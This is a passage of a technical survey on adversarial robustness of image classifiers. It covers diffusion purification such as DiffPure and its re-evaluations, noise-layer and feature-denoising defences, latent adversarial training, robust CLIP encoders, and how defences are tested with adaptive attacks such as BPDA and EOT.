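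Here η is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* rises from 0 to 1. At t* = 0.1, one of the CIFAR-10 settings, the usual schedule gives α ≈ 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps relative to the picture, compared with an attacker's limit of 8. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model from t* back to 0 in small steps. At each step, a network estimates how to make the image more like real pictures with that much noise, and DiffPure moves the image in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

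The perturbation survives if t* is too small, but if t* is too large, the noise also destroys the object in the picture, and the model may draw something else. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

They proved two theorems about this process. One shows that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the noise increases. The other limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original to

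‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S

where γ grows with t*, C depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and S limits the size of the network's output. Neither theorem guarantees the right label. The distance limit is smallest at t* = 0, when there is no purification at all. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is more than 26, on a scale where an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5. DiffPure's robustness is therefore only a measurement.

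In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported strong results for DiffPure: 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 40.93% to 44.39% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, depending on the classifier. Against the three attacks that had exposed the specificity of adversarial training, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs at prediction time, which Nie and colleagues considered too high for real-time use. A later version by Lee and Kim purifies each CIFAR-10 image eight times in a row and averages ten such runs, which takes about 4,700 denoising steps per image.

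### The re-evaluations of DiffPure

Because ordinary backpropagation through every denoising step takes too much memory, Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. Lee and Kim found that errors in the numerical solver can make this gradient inaccurate. For the gradient computation only, they replaced the purifier with a version that removes the same noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They also averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84% with theirs. Under AutoAttack, which was not designed for random defences, it was 63.60%.

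*DiffAttack* (2023), a white-box attack on purifiers that is unrelated to the latent-code attack of the same name, reports robust accuracy of 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% under PGD with full gradients. These three results are close to one in the original DiffPure paper, where robust accuracy was only 39.86% after Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger, but the later results suggest that much of the difference came from randomness making the attack harder to compute.

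Randomness also makes successful attacks harder to count, because the same image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier in 10% of purifications. It will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote of the classifications, the attack almost never works.

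Wang, Fu and colleagues tested each image ten times in *DiffHammer* (2024). Their attack looks for purifications that share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight, because averaging the gradients from all purifications can cancel out useful directions. Kassis and colleagues also tested each image ten times, and they found errors in earlier code for computing gradients. In one case, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With the errors fixed, standard AutoAttack did about as well as the specialised attacks.

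| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | What counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | one purification | 46.84% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | average over ten | 42.54% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | all ten | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | majority of ten | 39.45% |
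| Kassis and colleagues | all ten | 17.19% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues found that requiring all ten purifications to be correct lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 90.98% to 76.56% even without an attack. The figures for all ten therefore apply to a service that lets an attacker keep trying, and aren't directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a deterministic network. Majority-vote accuracy is a fairer comparison, and at 39.45% it is far below what adversarial training achieves. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so the standard error is about three points, but the gap is many times larger.

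On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.71% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, slightly below the 40.93% originally reported and close to the 39.11% of the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Kassis and colleagues used a different classifier and more attack iterations, and measured 29.69% by majority vote over eight purifications.

Kassis and colleagues also challenge the idea that purification returns an image to the set of natural pictures. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker who has its gradients can choose an input that makes it produce a misclassified picture. They describe the attack figuratively as changing the purifier's parameters, but the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities* supports their broader point by finding that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation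 into a consistent direction.

Such tests take a lot of compute. In *Keep It Real* (2025), attacking 64 images took two days on two A100 GPUs, even against a weakened purifier with nine diffusion steps. The attack reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

### Transfer attacks on DiffPure

More surprisingly, Zhao and colleagues reported that DiffPure is vulnerable to attackers who have no access to the purifier or the classifier. They computed perturbations on other networks, called surrogates, and submitted the images to several defences. The table gives the share of images each defence misclassified. The PGD and RFA attacks both use a ResNet-50 surrogate, but RFA's is adversarially trained. The CDA attack trains a generator to produce the perturbations. The NRP defence is a purification network trained on adversarial images.

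| Defence | No attack | PGD | CDA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 62.0% |

Against DiffPure, PGD raises the error rate only about five percentage points above that on clean images, while CDA and RFA raise it more than fifty. Against NRP, PGD causes more errors than CDA and RFA. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to DiffPure's Gaussian noise, which hides PGD's sharp pixel-to-pixel changes better than CDA's perturbations, which vary smoothly over larger areas.

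The noise levels make this plausible. In the ImageNet setting that Zhao and colleagues used, DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 66 brightness steps relative to the picture, which hides a 16-step change to a single pixel. But averaging over a block of 8 × 8 pixels reduces the noise to about 8 steps, so a uniform 16-step change across the block stands out. Natural pictures contain a lot of smooth variation, so the denoising network will probably keep this change.

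Zhao and colleagues tested these attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 at which Nie and colleagues reported ImageNet robustness. The experiment therefore doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' description of the attacks as within DiffPure's claimed norm bounds. Nie and colleagues did use 16/255, but for classifiers of face photographs. The larger budget makes these attacks much more successful. Against an undefended DenseNet-121, halving it to 8/255 reduced CDA's success from 99.2% to 45.4% and RFA's from 77.7% to 22.7%. The experiment shows that DiffPure's protection depends on the type of perturbation, but not whether a transfer attack would succeed at 4/255.

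The "transfer-based" attacks that Wang, Fu and colleagues tested don't settle this, because they are designed to transfer from one random purification to another, not from an undefended surrogate. The explanation about smooth noise has better support. Kassis and colleagues designed a white-box attack that spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels, and it cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to 3.13% or less even under a majority vote. The attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of a pixel norm, so this figure shouldn't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ results.

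### Newer purifiers and combinations

ADBM is meant to address the weaknesses of DiffPure. According to *FlowPure* (2025), it fine-tunes the diffusion model on adversarial noise and then purifies images in the same way as DiffPure. This makes purification more like adversarial training and somewhat less independent of particular attacks.

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found that the evaluation had left out the gradient through the guidance, which is the only route from the image to the output. When they included it, robust accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote.

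*AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a new purifier with AutoAttack, using full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training. It also cites evidence that PGD averaged over random purifications is a stronger attack on diffusion models than AutoAttack. AutoAttack may therefore overstate a purifier's robustness relative to that of an adversarially trained network, even on the same benchmark.

Nie and colleagues found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness. Lee and Kim found the opposite with a stronger attack: the robustness of one such classifier fell from 69.03% alone to 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. Wang, Fu and colleagues also measured a drop, from 60.0% to between 52% and 54%, depending on the attack. A likely reason is that the attacker can also exploit the denoising network, which nobody trained to resist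 attacks.

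## Defences that alter or add noise to embeddings

An attacker can rarely change an embedding directly, but a defender controls the network and can act at any layer. If g maps the image x to an embedding and h maps that embedding to a prediction, the defender can replace h(g(x)) with h(T(g(x))), where T adds noise to the embedding or filters it. The defender can also change only the training, either by training the network on altered embeddings or by training it to keep the embedding stable when the image changes.

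| Defence | What it does | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise layers | add Gaussian noise | before every convolution | training and inference |
| Random Spiking | replaces some activations with noise | after the first convolution | training, optionally inference |
| Feature denoising | averages features across the image | after four groups of layers | training and inference |
| BlurNet | blurs features, or penalises abrupt changes in them | after the first convolution | training and inference (the penalty only in training) |
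| Latent adversarial training | adds worst-case noise | one chosen layer | training only |
| FARE | keeps the embeddings of attacked images near the originals | the encoder's output | training only |

### Noise layers

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, sort random defences by whether the noise enters the input, the output of hidden layers or the weights. Random Self-Ensemble, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, uses the first two. Its noise layer replaces its input z with

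z + η, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

A noise layer precedes every convolution, so the first acts on the pixels. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 for the pixels and 0.1 everywhere else. To classify an image, the defender runs the network several times with fresh noise and adds up the class probabilities. Clean accuracy stops improving after about ten runs.

Training minimises the average loss over the noise, which is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose two runs give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average of the two losses is 0.40, while the loss of the average probability, 0.7, is 0.36. For small noise, the average loss is approximately

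L + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise. Liu, Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra term as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. That step is loose, because the term measures curvature rather than slope, and the argument assumes a convex loss.

The noise has to be present in training. Adding it only at inference, to a normally trained network, reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack. Noise in training alone gave less protection against weak attacks than noise at both stages.

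Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, adapted to the defence's randomness, the defended network classified 86.1% of images correctly at c = 0.03, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier defence and 8.9% for an undefended network. The constant c weighs the attack's success against distortion but does not limit the distortion. At c = 0.2, the defended network's accuracy was only 34.75%.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) got a less favourable result in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which compared noise layers with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their white-box attack used the expected gradient over the noise, and the other attacks used only the model's scores.

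| Attack | Undefended | Noise layers | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (white-box) | 0.0% | 23.5% | 48.3% |
| NES (scores) | 0.0% | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| SPSA (scores) | 0.0% | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| NATTACK (scores) | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

NES and SPSA estimate a gradient by comparing scores at random nearby points, and the network's noise hides the differences between those scores. NATTACK instead learns a distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial. BIM found adversarial examples for most images, so the figures under NES and SPSA are high because the noise hides these examples. The original defence was aimed at ℓ2 attacks, which may partly explain the low white-box figure.

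Researchers were adding noise to hidden layers before 2017. According to *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Jin, Dundar and Culurciello added Gaussian noise to the input and some hidden layers during training in 2015. In February 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues published a very similar design, which they justified with differential privacy, a theory of how much an output may reveal about its input. Liu, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this design resembles theirs and point out that their paper appeared first.

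Later versions learn the noise instead of fixing σ. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) train the strength of the noise added to each layer's activations or weights, and combine this with adversarial training. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) lists several successors and describes its method as the first to add learnable feature noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

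Attackers can also account for the noise. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) included the noise level σ in the attacker's loss, and even a single FGSM step exposed a weakness in a digit classifier with noise at its first layer.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares structured noise inside a network with Gaussian noise on the training images. The internal noise worked better against medium and strong attacks, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The experiments include a vision transformer attacked with PGD, but with only four fine-tuning runs per setting.

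### Random Spiking

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) introduces Random Spiking, which replaces some activations with random values instead of adding noise to them. Each unit after the first convolution keeps its value with probability p and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between the smallest and largest activations in that layer for the current batch. No gradient flows back through a replaced unit. Dropout, a common training method, is similar but replaces activations with zeros. At inference, the defender can turn the replacement off or average several runs with it on.

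Ge and colleagues also tried putting the spikes in later layers, but this reduced accuracy. They suggest that a late spike leaves too few layers to deal with the noise and blocks the gradient to more of the network.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 against a standard network, 0.32 against one with Random Spiking, and 0.39 when adversarial training was added to Random Spiking. Dropout with the same adversarial training reached only 0.18, so the spikes made a difference on this dataset. They made no difference on handwritten digits (2.06 compared with 2.12). The CIFAR-10 distances are all below the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so an attacker with that budget would probably succeed on most images.

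### Filtering the feature maps

Adversarial noise that is faint in the pixels can be obvious in the feature maps, the grids of activations that convolutions produce. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, show maps that light up mainly on the object in a clean image and all over the picture in an attacked one. Their denoising block has three steps:

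1. A filter smooths the incoming feature map.
2. A 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position, processes the result.
3. The block adds this to the original feature map.

They tried simple filters, such as the mean or median over 3 × 3 positions. If eight activations are 1 and the centre is 10, the mean filter replaces the centre with 2 and the median filter with 1. The best filter, non-local means, draws on the whole map:

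yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the weight wᵢⱼ is large if the features at positions i and j are similar. In the best version the weights sum to 1, which makes the calculation equivalent to self-attention, the central operation of a transformer.

Xie and colleagues reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD at ℓ∞ 16/255, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. But they also trained the whole network on adversarial images, so only an ablation can show how much the blocks contributed. They ran one, using the same adversarial training with and without the blocks.

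| Test | ResNet-152 | With four denoising blocks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% | 3.2 |
| PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 |
| Five black-box attacks, 32/255 | 43.1% | 46.4% | 3.3 |
| No attack | 62.3% | 65.3% | 3.0 |

The blocks therefore account for about three of the 28 points by which the network beat the earlier method. Most of the rest came from a different network and better adversarial training. The blocks also raise accuracy on unattacked images by three points. Among images the network classifies correctly when unattacked, they reduce the success rate of the 2,000-step attack only from roughly 37% to 35%, so most of the gain seems to come from a better adversarially trained classifier rather than from removing adversarial noise.

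Another control tested whether any extra layer would be enough. Blocks with the 1 × 1 convolution but no filter scored 44.1% against the black-box attacks, so about one of the 3.3 points came from the added layer. The simple local filters scored 43.6% to 44.4%, no better than no filter, although they helped against PGD. The convolution also matters, since accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8% without it.

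Xie and colleagues tested the denoising blocks without adversarial training only on clean images, where the blocks changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) therefore say it is unclear how much robustness denoising provides by itself.

The white-box figures above all come from targeted attacks, where the attacker must make the model predict a randomly chosen class. This is much harder than causing any mistake. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that under untargeted attacks, the denoising network kept only 7.5% accuracy at 16/255. At 4/255, a denoising network had 38.9%, while plain adversarial training had 39.7%. In the same year, Dong, Fu and colleagues found the denoising network the most robust of their eight ImageNet models to white-box attacks, but they attributed this to its adversarial training.

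BlurNet has a narrower purpose, which is to stop an attack that makes a classifier misread stop signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Raju and Lipasti noticed that the stickers cause spikes in the first layer's feature maps, and blurred each map separately to flatten them. They computed attacks on the unprotected network and tried them on copies with a blur in different places:

| Blur | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
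|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3 × 3 on the image | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 × 5 on the image | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3 × 3 on the feature maps | 100% | 65% |
| 5 × 5 on the feature maps | 87.5% | 17.5% |

The test used 40 pictures of stop signs, so each picture counts for 2.5 points.

They then replaced the fixed blur with training penalties that encourage smooth feature maps, and attacked each resulting model with the same penalty added to the attacker's loss. With one penalty, the attack's success rate for the most vulnerable target label rose from 10% to 47.5%. Another penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring activations, and with it the rate rose only from 17.5% to 20%. Ordinary adversarial training had also held the original attack to 20%. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255 instead of placing stickers, PGD succeeded every time against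 every version of BlurNet.

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, use the network's first layer as the filter. On CIFAR-10, they widen its kernels from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, increase their number from 16 to 256 and add a step that keeps the largest activation in each neighbourhood. Without adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 55.1%, but with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. On ImageNet, they report that the layer isn't enough without adversarial training.

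In vision transformers, a filter can act on tokens, the vectors that represent image patches. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random transformations to tokens with unusual statistics, which are treated as signs of an adversarial patch. The defence needs no training and runs only at inference. Accuracy under four kinds of patch attack stayed within 2–3% of the clean level. An attacker who knows the selection rule could try to design a patch whose tokens have ordinary statistics, which is a harder test than a standard patch attack.

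### Training on worst-case embeddings

Latent adversarial training adds noise to an embedding during training, but chooses the noise to do as much damage as possible. Kumari and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and fine-tuned it for a few more passes through the data on a weighted sum of two losses:

ω · L(f(x + δ), y) + (1 − ω) · L(h(g(x) + η), y)

During training, PGD finds a perturbation δ to the pixels and a perturbation η to the embedding at one internal layer. η is limited to the per-entry embedding budget measured earlier from pixel attacks. At inference, the network runs normally, with no added noise.

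They compared this with two controls, one that only continued the adversarial training and one that used the same combined loss with Gaussian noise as η. The table gives robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

| Images | More adversarial training | Gaussian η | Worst-case η |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| Street-view house numbers | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
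| Handwritten digits | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

The Gaussian control shows that not just any noise at that layer would have helped. The results also show that training on altered embeddings can protect against altered images, even though an attacker who changes only pixels may be unable to produce many of those embeddings. Kumari and colleagues report the best layer for each dataset, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Their figures were measured with PGD and aren't comparable with those on RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, because AutoAttack tends to give lower figures.

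Perturbing intermediate activations to make a network more robust predates the work of Kumari and colleagues, who cite 2018 work by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. They say their own work differs because it tests against a stronger attack and focuses on the weakness of inner layers. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) extends the min-max problem to a set of perturbations, one for each of several layers.

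The best layer to perturb seems to be an early one in some networks. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) compared layers for both clean and robust performance, and chose the first layer after the convolutions in convolutional networks and a fairly early layer in transformers. Its ImageNet experiments also include a control with random embedding noise of the same size as the worst-case noise.

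### Keeping CLIP's embeddings in place

A more robust CLIP image encoder could protect every larger system that uses it. But if fine-tuning changes the embeddings of clean images, the systems built on them may stop working properly. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), addresses both problems with one loss. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the one in training:

minimise over φ the sum over images of [ max over allowed δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

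The inner maximum is a feature-loss attack, which PGD computes by changing pixels. The outer step adjusts the encoder to move the attacked image's embedding back towards the original one. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, a small loss also guarantees that clean images keep nearly the same embeddings. The method needs neither labels nor the text encoder, and a language model that already uses CLIP can switch to the new encoder without retraining.

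In the earlier CLIP example, an image had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the caption for "cat" and 0.22 with the one for "dog". Suppose the image and caption embeddings all have length 1. If an attack moves the image's embedding by at most 0.02, the 0.06 gap between the two scores can shrink by at most 0.04, so "cat" still has the higher score.

FARE adds no noise to the embedding. It is adversarial training on pixels with a loss that compares embeddings instead of labels.

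*Sim-CLIP* (2024) replaces the squared distance with cosine similarity. It argues that in high dimensions an image may be almost as far from its own attacked version as from an image of another class. But for embeddings of length 1,

‖a − b‖₂² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the two measures rank every pair identically, and high dimension can't favour one over the other. They differ only when the lengths of the embeddings vary, because cosine ignores length. A second difference is that Sim-CLIP uses a Siamese design, in which the same encoder processes the clean and the attacked image. A loss that only compares those two outputs would be perfect for an encoder that gave every image the same embedding, so such a design needs a safeguard that FARE gets from its fixed φ₀.

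*FPT-Noise* (2025) instead protects CLIP at inference with noise that depends on the image. Its ablation tests replaced this noise with random noise, replaced the threshold with that of an earlier method, TTC, and removed a component that adapts to the scene. The paper concludes that all three parts are necessary. Replacing only the noise is the most informative test, because it separates the benefit of the designed noise from that of noise in general.

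### When internal noise is input noise

If the first layer is linear, with output z = Wx + b, adding noise η to the pixels x changes z by Wη. A defence that adds Gaussian noise with covariance σ²WWᵀ to z is therefore equivalent, in training and at inference, to one that adds Gaussian noise with covariance σ²I to the pixels. Similarly, latent adversarial training at this layer is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training if the defender limits the perturbation of z to the set of all Wδ with δ within the pixel budget.

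Noise layers add independent noise of equal strength to every entry of the embedding, rather than using that covariance. In the earlier two-pixel encoder, z = (2x₁, 0.1x₂), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both entries corresponds to pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on x₁ and 1 on x₂, which is as large as the whole brightness range.

Often no pixel noise matches the noise added to an embedding. For the earlier layer that turns a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 numbers, at least 95% of the variance of independent noise added to those numbers lies in directions that no pixel noise can produce.

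Blurring the output of a convolution gives exactly the same result as blurring the image first, except near the borders, if the convolution visits every pixel position and no activation function comes before the blur. The advantage that Raju and Lipasti measured for blurring feature maps must therefore come from cases where these conditions don't hold. For example, if the convolution skips positions, a 3 × 3 blur of the feature map covers a wider area of the image than a 3 × 3 blur of the pixels.

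Beyond the first activation function, the equivalence is only approximate. Small pixel noise produces embedding noise with covariance of about σ²JJᵀ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. J changes from image to image, so in general no fixed noise distribution at a deeper layer can reproduce the effect of pixel noise for every image. For example, a ReLU unit with a clearly negative input still outputs zero when small noise is added to the pixels, but noise added after the ReLU changes that value.

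A guarantee for the embedding can still carry over to the pixels. If the defender adds Gaussian noise at one layer and takes a vote, the randomised smoothing theorem gives a radius R within which the embedding can move without changing the label. If the encoder is L-Lipschitz, no pixel perturbation shorter than R/L can change the label. In the two-pixel encoder, L is 2, so a radius of 0.64 in the embedding guarantees a radius of 0.32 in the pixels.

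## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

A paper on a new defence usually claims that the method protects the classifier and that nobody has used it before. The method's novelty matters little if it doesn't protect the classifier. Anyone can check that an attack works by running the classifier on the altered images, but a defence is harder to check. High robust accuracy shows only that the attacks the developers tried failed, and they could have failed because of a mistake in the attack code rather than because the defence works.

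Developers need to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one that exploits full knowledge of the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, borrow this reasoning from cryptography, where designers assume that the opponent knows the algorithm and keep only a key secret. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs. Random noise that the defender draws afresh for every prediction meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

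### Gradient masking

PGD and most other strong attacks follow a gradient, so a defence can stop them by gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace it to three causes:

- **Non-differentiable steps.** Rounding is the simplest example. Numerical errors can have the same effect, as with the very large logits that stall cross-entropy attacks.
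- **Randomness.** If the defence changes at random from one run to the next, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next.
- **Long computations.** Some defences run a network many times in a row, and backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the runs. Fifty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.00001, and fifty factors of 1.25 to about 70,000. Neither gives the attacker a usable gradient.

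A developer can mask gradients by accident. For example, a developer who adds a rounding step to remove adversarial noise may see PGD fail and conclude that the noise is gone.

### BPDA and EOT

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that block the gradient. Suppose a defence applies a transformation T to the image before the classifier f sees it. The attacker computes f(T(x)) as usual, but replaces T with a similar, differentiable function when backpropagating. If T changes the image only slightly, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, which gives

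∇f(T(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point T(x)

In the earlier example of two-bit rounding, a brightness of 124 becomes 85. Suppose the classifier is right only when the rounded value is below 100. The true gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. With BPDA, the attacker can tell that a higher rounded value would hurt the classifier, and raises the pixel one step at a time. The rounded value stays at 85 for 125, 126 and 127. At 128 it becomes 170 and the classifier is wrong, after four of the usual eight steps.

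The replacement should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, their attacks became much weaker or failed completely.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defence n times at each step, with fresh randomness tᵢ each time, and averages the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

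Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 1, and the randomness adds normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the right sign 63% of the time, and averaging over 40 runs raises this to 98%.

When a defence averages predictions over randomised copies of the input, an attack on it has to include that averaging at every step. Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the resulting predictions. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead backpropagated through the blending and averaging at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same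 network without the defence.

When a defence runs a long computation, the attacker can use BPDA, which replaces the defence with a simpler function when computing gradients, or search over a different variable that avoids the long loop. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that replacing a diffusion purifier with a function that returns its input doesn't work well. Attackers therefore use a purifier with fewer steps, as Lee and Kim did with DiffPure.

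Both tools are still used in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* tests its purifier with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 gradients at each step, on 512 images from each dataset. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. It uses BPDA for JPEG compression and averages over only two random draws per step. Using fewer draws saves computation but makes a failed attack harder to interpret.

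### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model each paper had set. The table shows four of the six. The datasets and perturbation budgets differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

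| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
| Dropping and restoring pixels, or rebuilding the image from clean patches | non-differentiable step and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | long computation | 46% | 9% |

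The developers of random resizing considered an attack that averages over many random patterns, which is what expectation over transformation (EOT) does, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The developers of another random defence tested it with only a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one its generator can produce, was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's search is imperfect, which happened to disrupt the attack and limit its success rate to 45%.

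The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its original claim.

By 2020, nearly every new defence was tested against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and, using existing techniques, substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

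Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen is not an estimate of the success rate across the whole literature. But they reported every defence they had selected, so the count doesn't come from leaving out failed attacks.

Many of the original evaluations used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence trains a separate detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The attack in its original evaluation maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An attack that raises both by 10 increases this loss, but the true class still wins by 15 to 13. A better optimiser can't fix this, because the loss doesn't measure the gap between the two scores.

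Some of the defences try to detect adversarial images and reject them. Tramèr and colleagues got past many of these with a feature-loss attack, which perturbs an image to bring its embedding close to that of a natural image from another class. A detector that relies on the embedding then receives one much like an ordinary image's.

They also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave lower robustness than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had shown the same pattern in 2018. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The attack used during training had been too weak to find the most useful images for the network to learn from.

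### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues put several of them in a checklist for developers and reviewers:

| Result | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | many small steps should do at least as well as one large step |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too |
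| Random noise succeeds where PGD fails | a working gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| A larger budget doesn't increase attack success | it allows every perturbation that the smaller budget allows |
| Doubling the number of steps increases attack success | the attack had not finished |
| Accuracy stays above chance at ℓ∞ = 0.5 | the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square |

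The last row can be worked out by arithmetic alone. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so it is at most 0.5 away from mid-grey. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every test image into the same grey picture, and the classifier can then do no better than guess. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy is at most 10%. If a paper reports 30% at this budget, its attack missed changes that would have fooled the classifier.

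Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, there was a sign that the white-box attack used to test it was too weak. The version with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. Mixup Inference had a related problem. On an adversarially trained network, the adaptive attack used to test it did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence.

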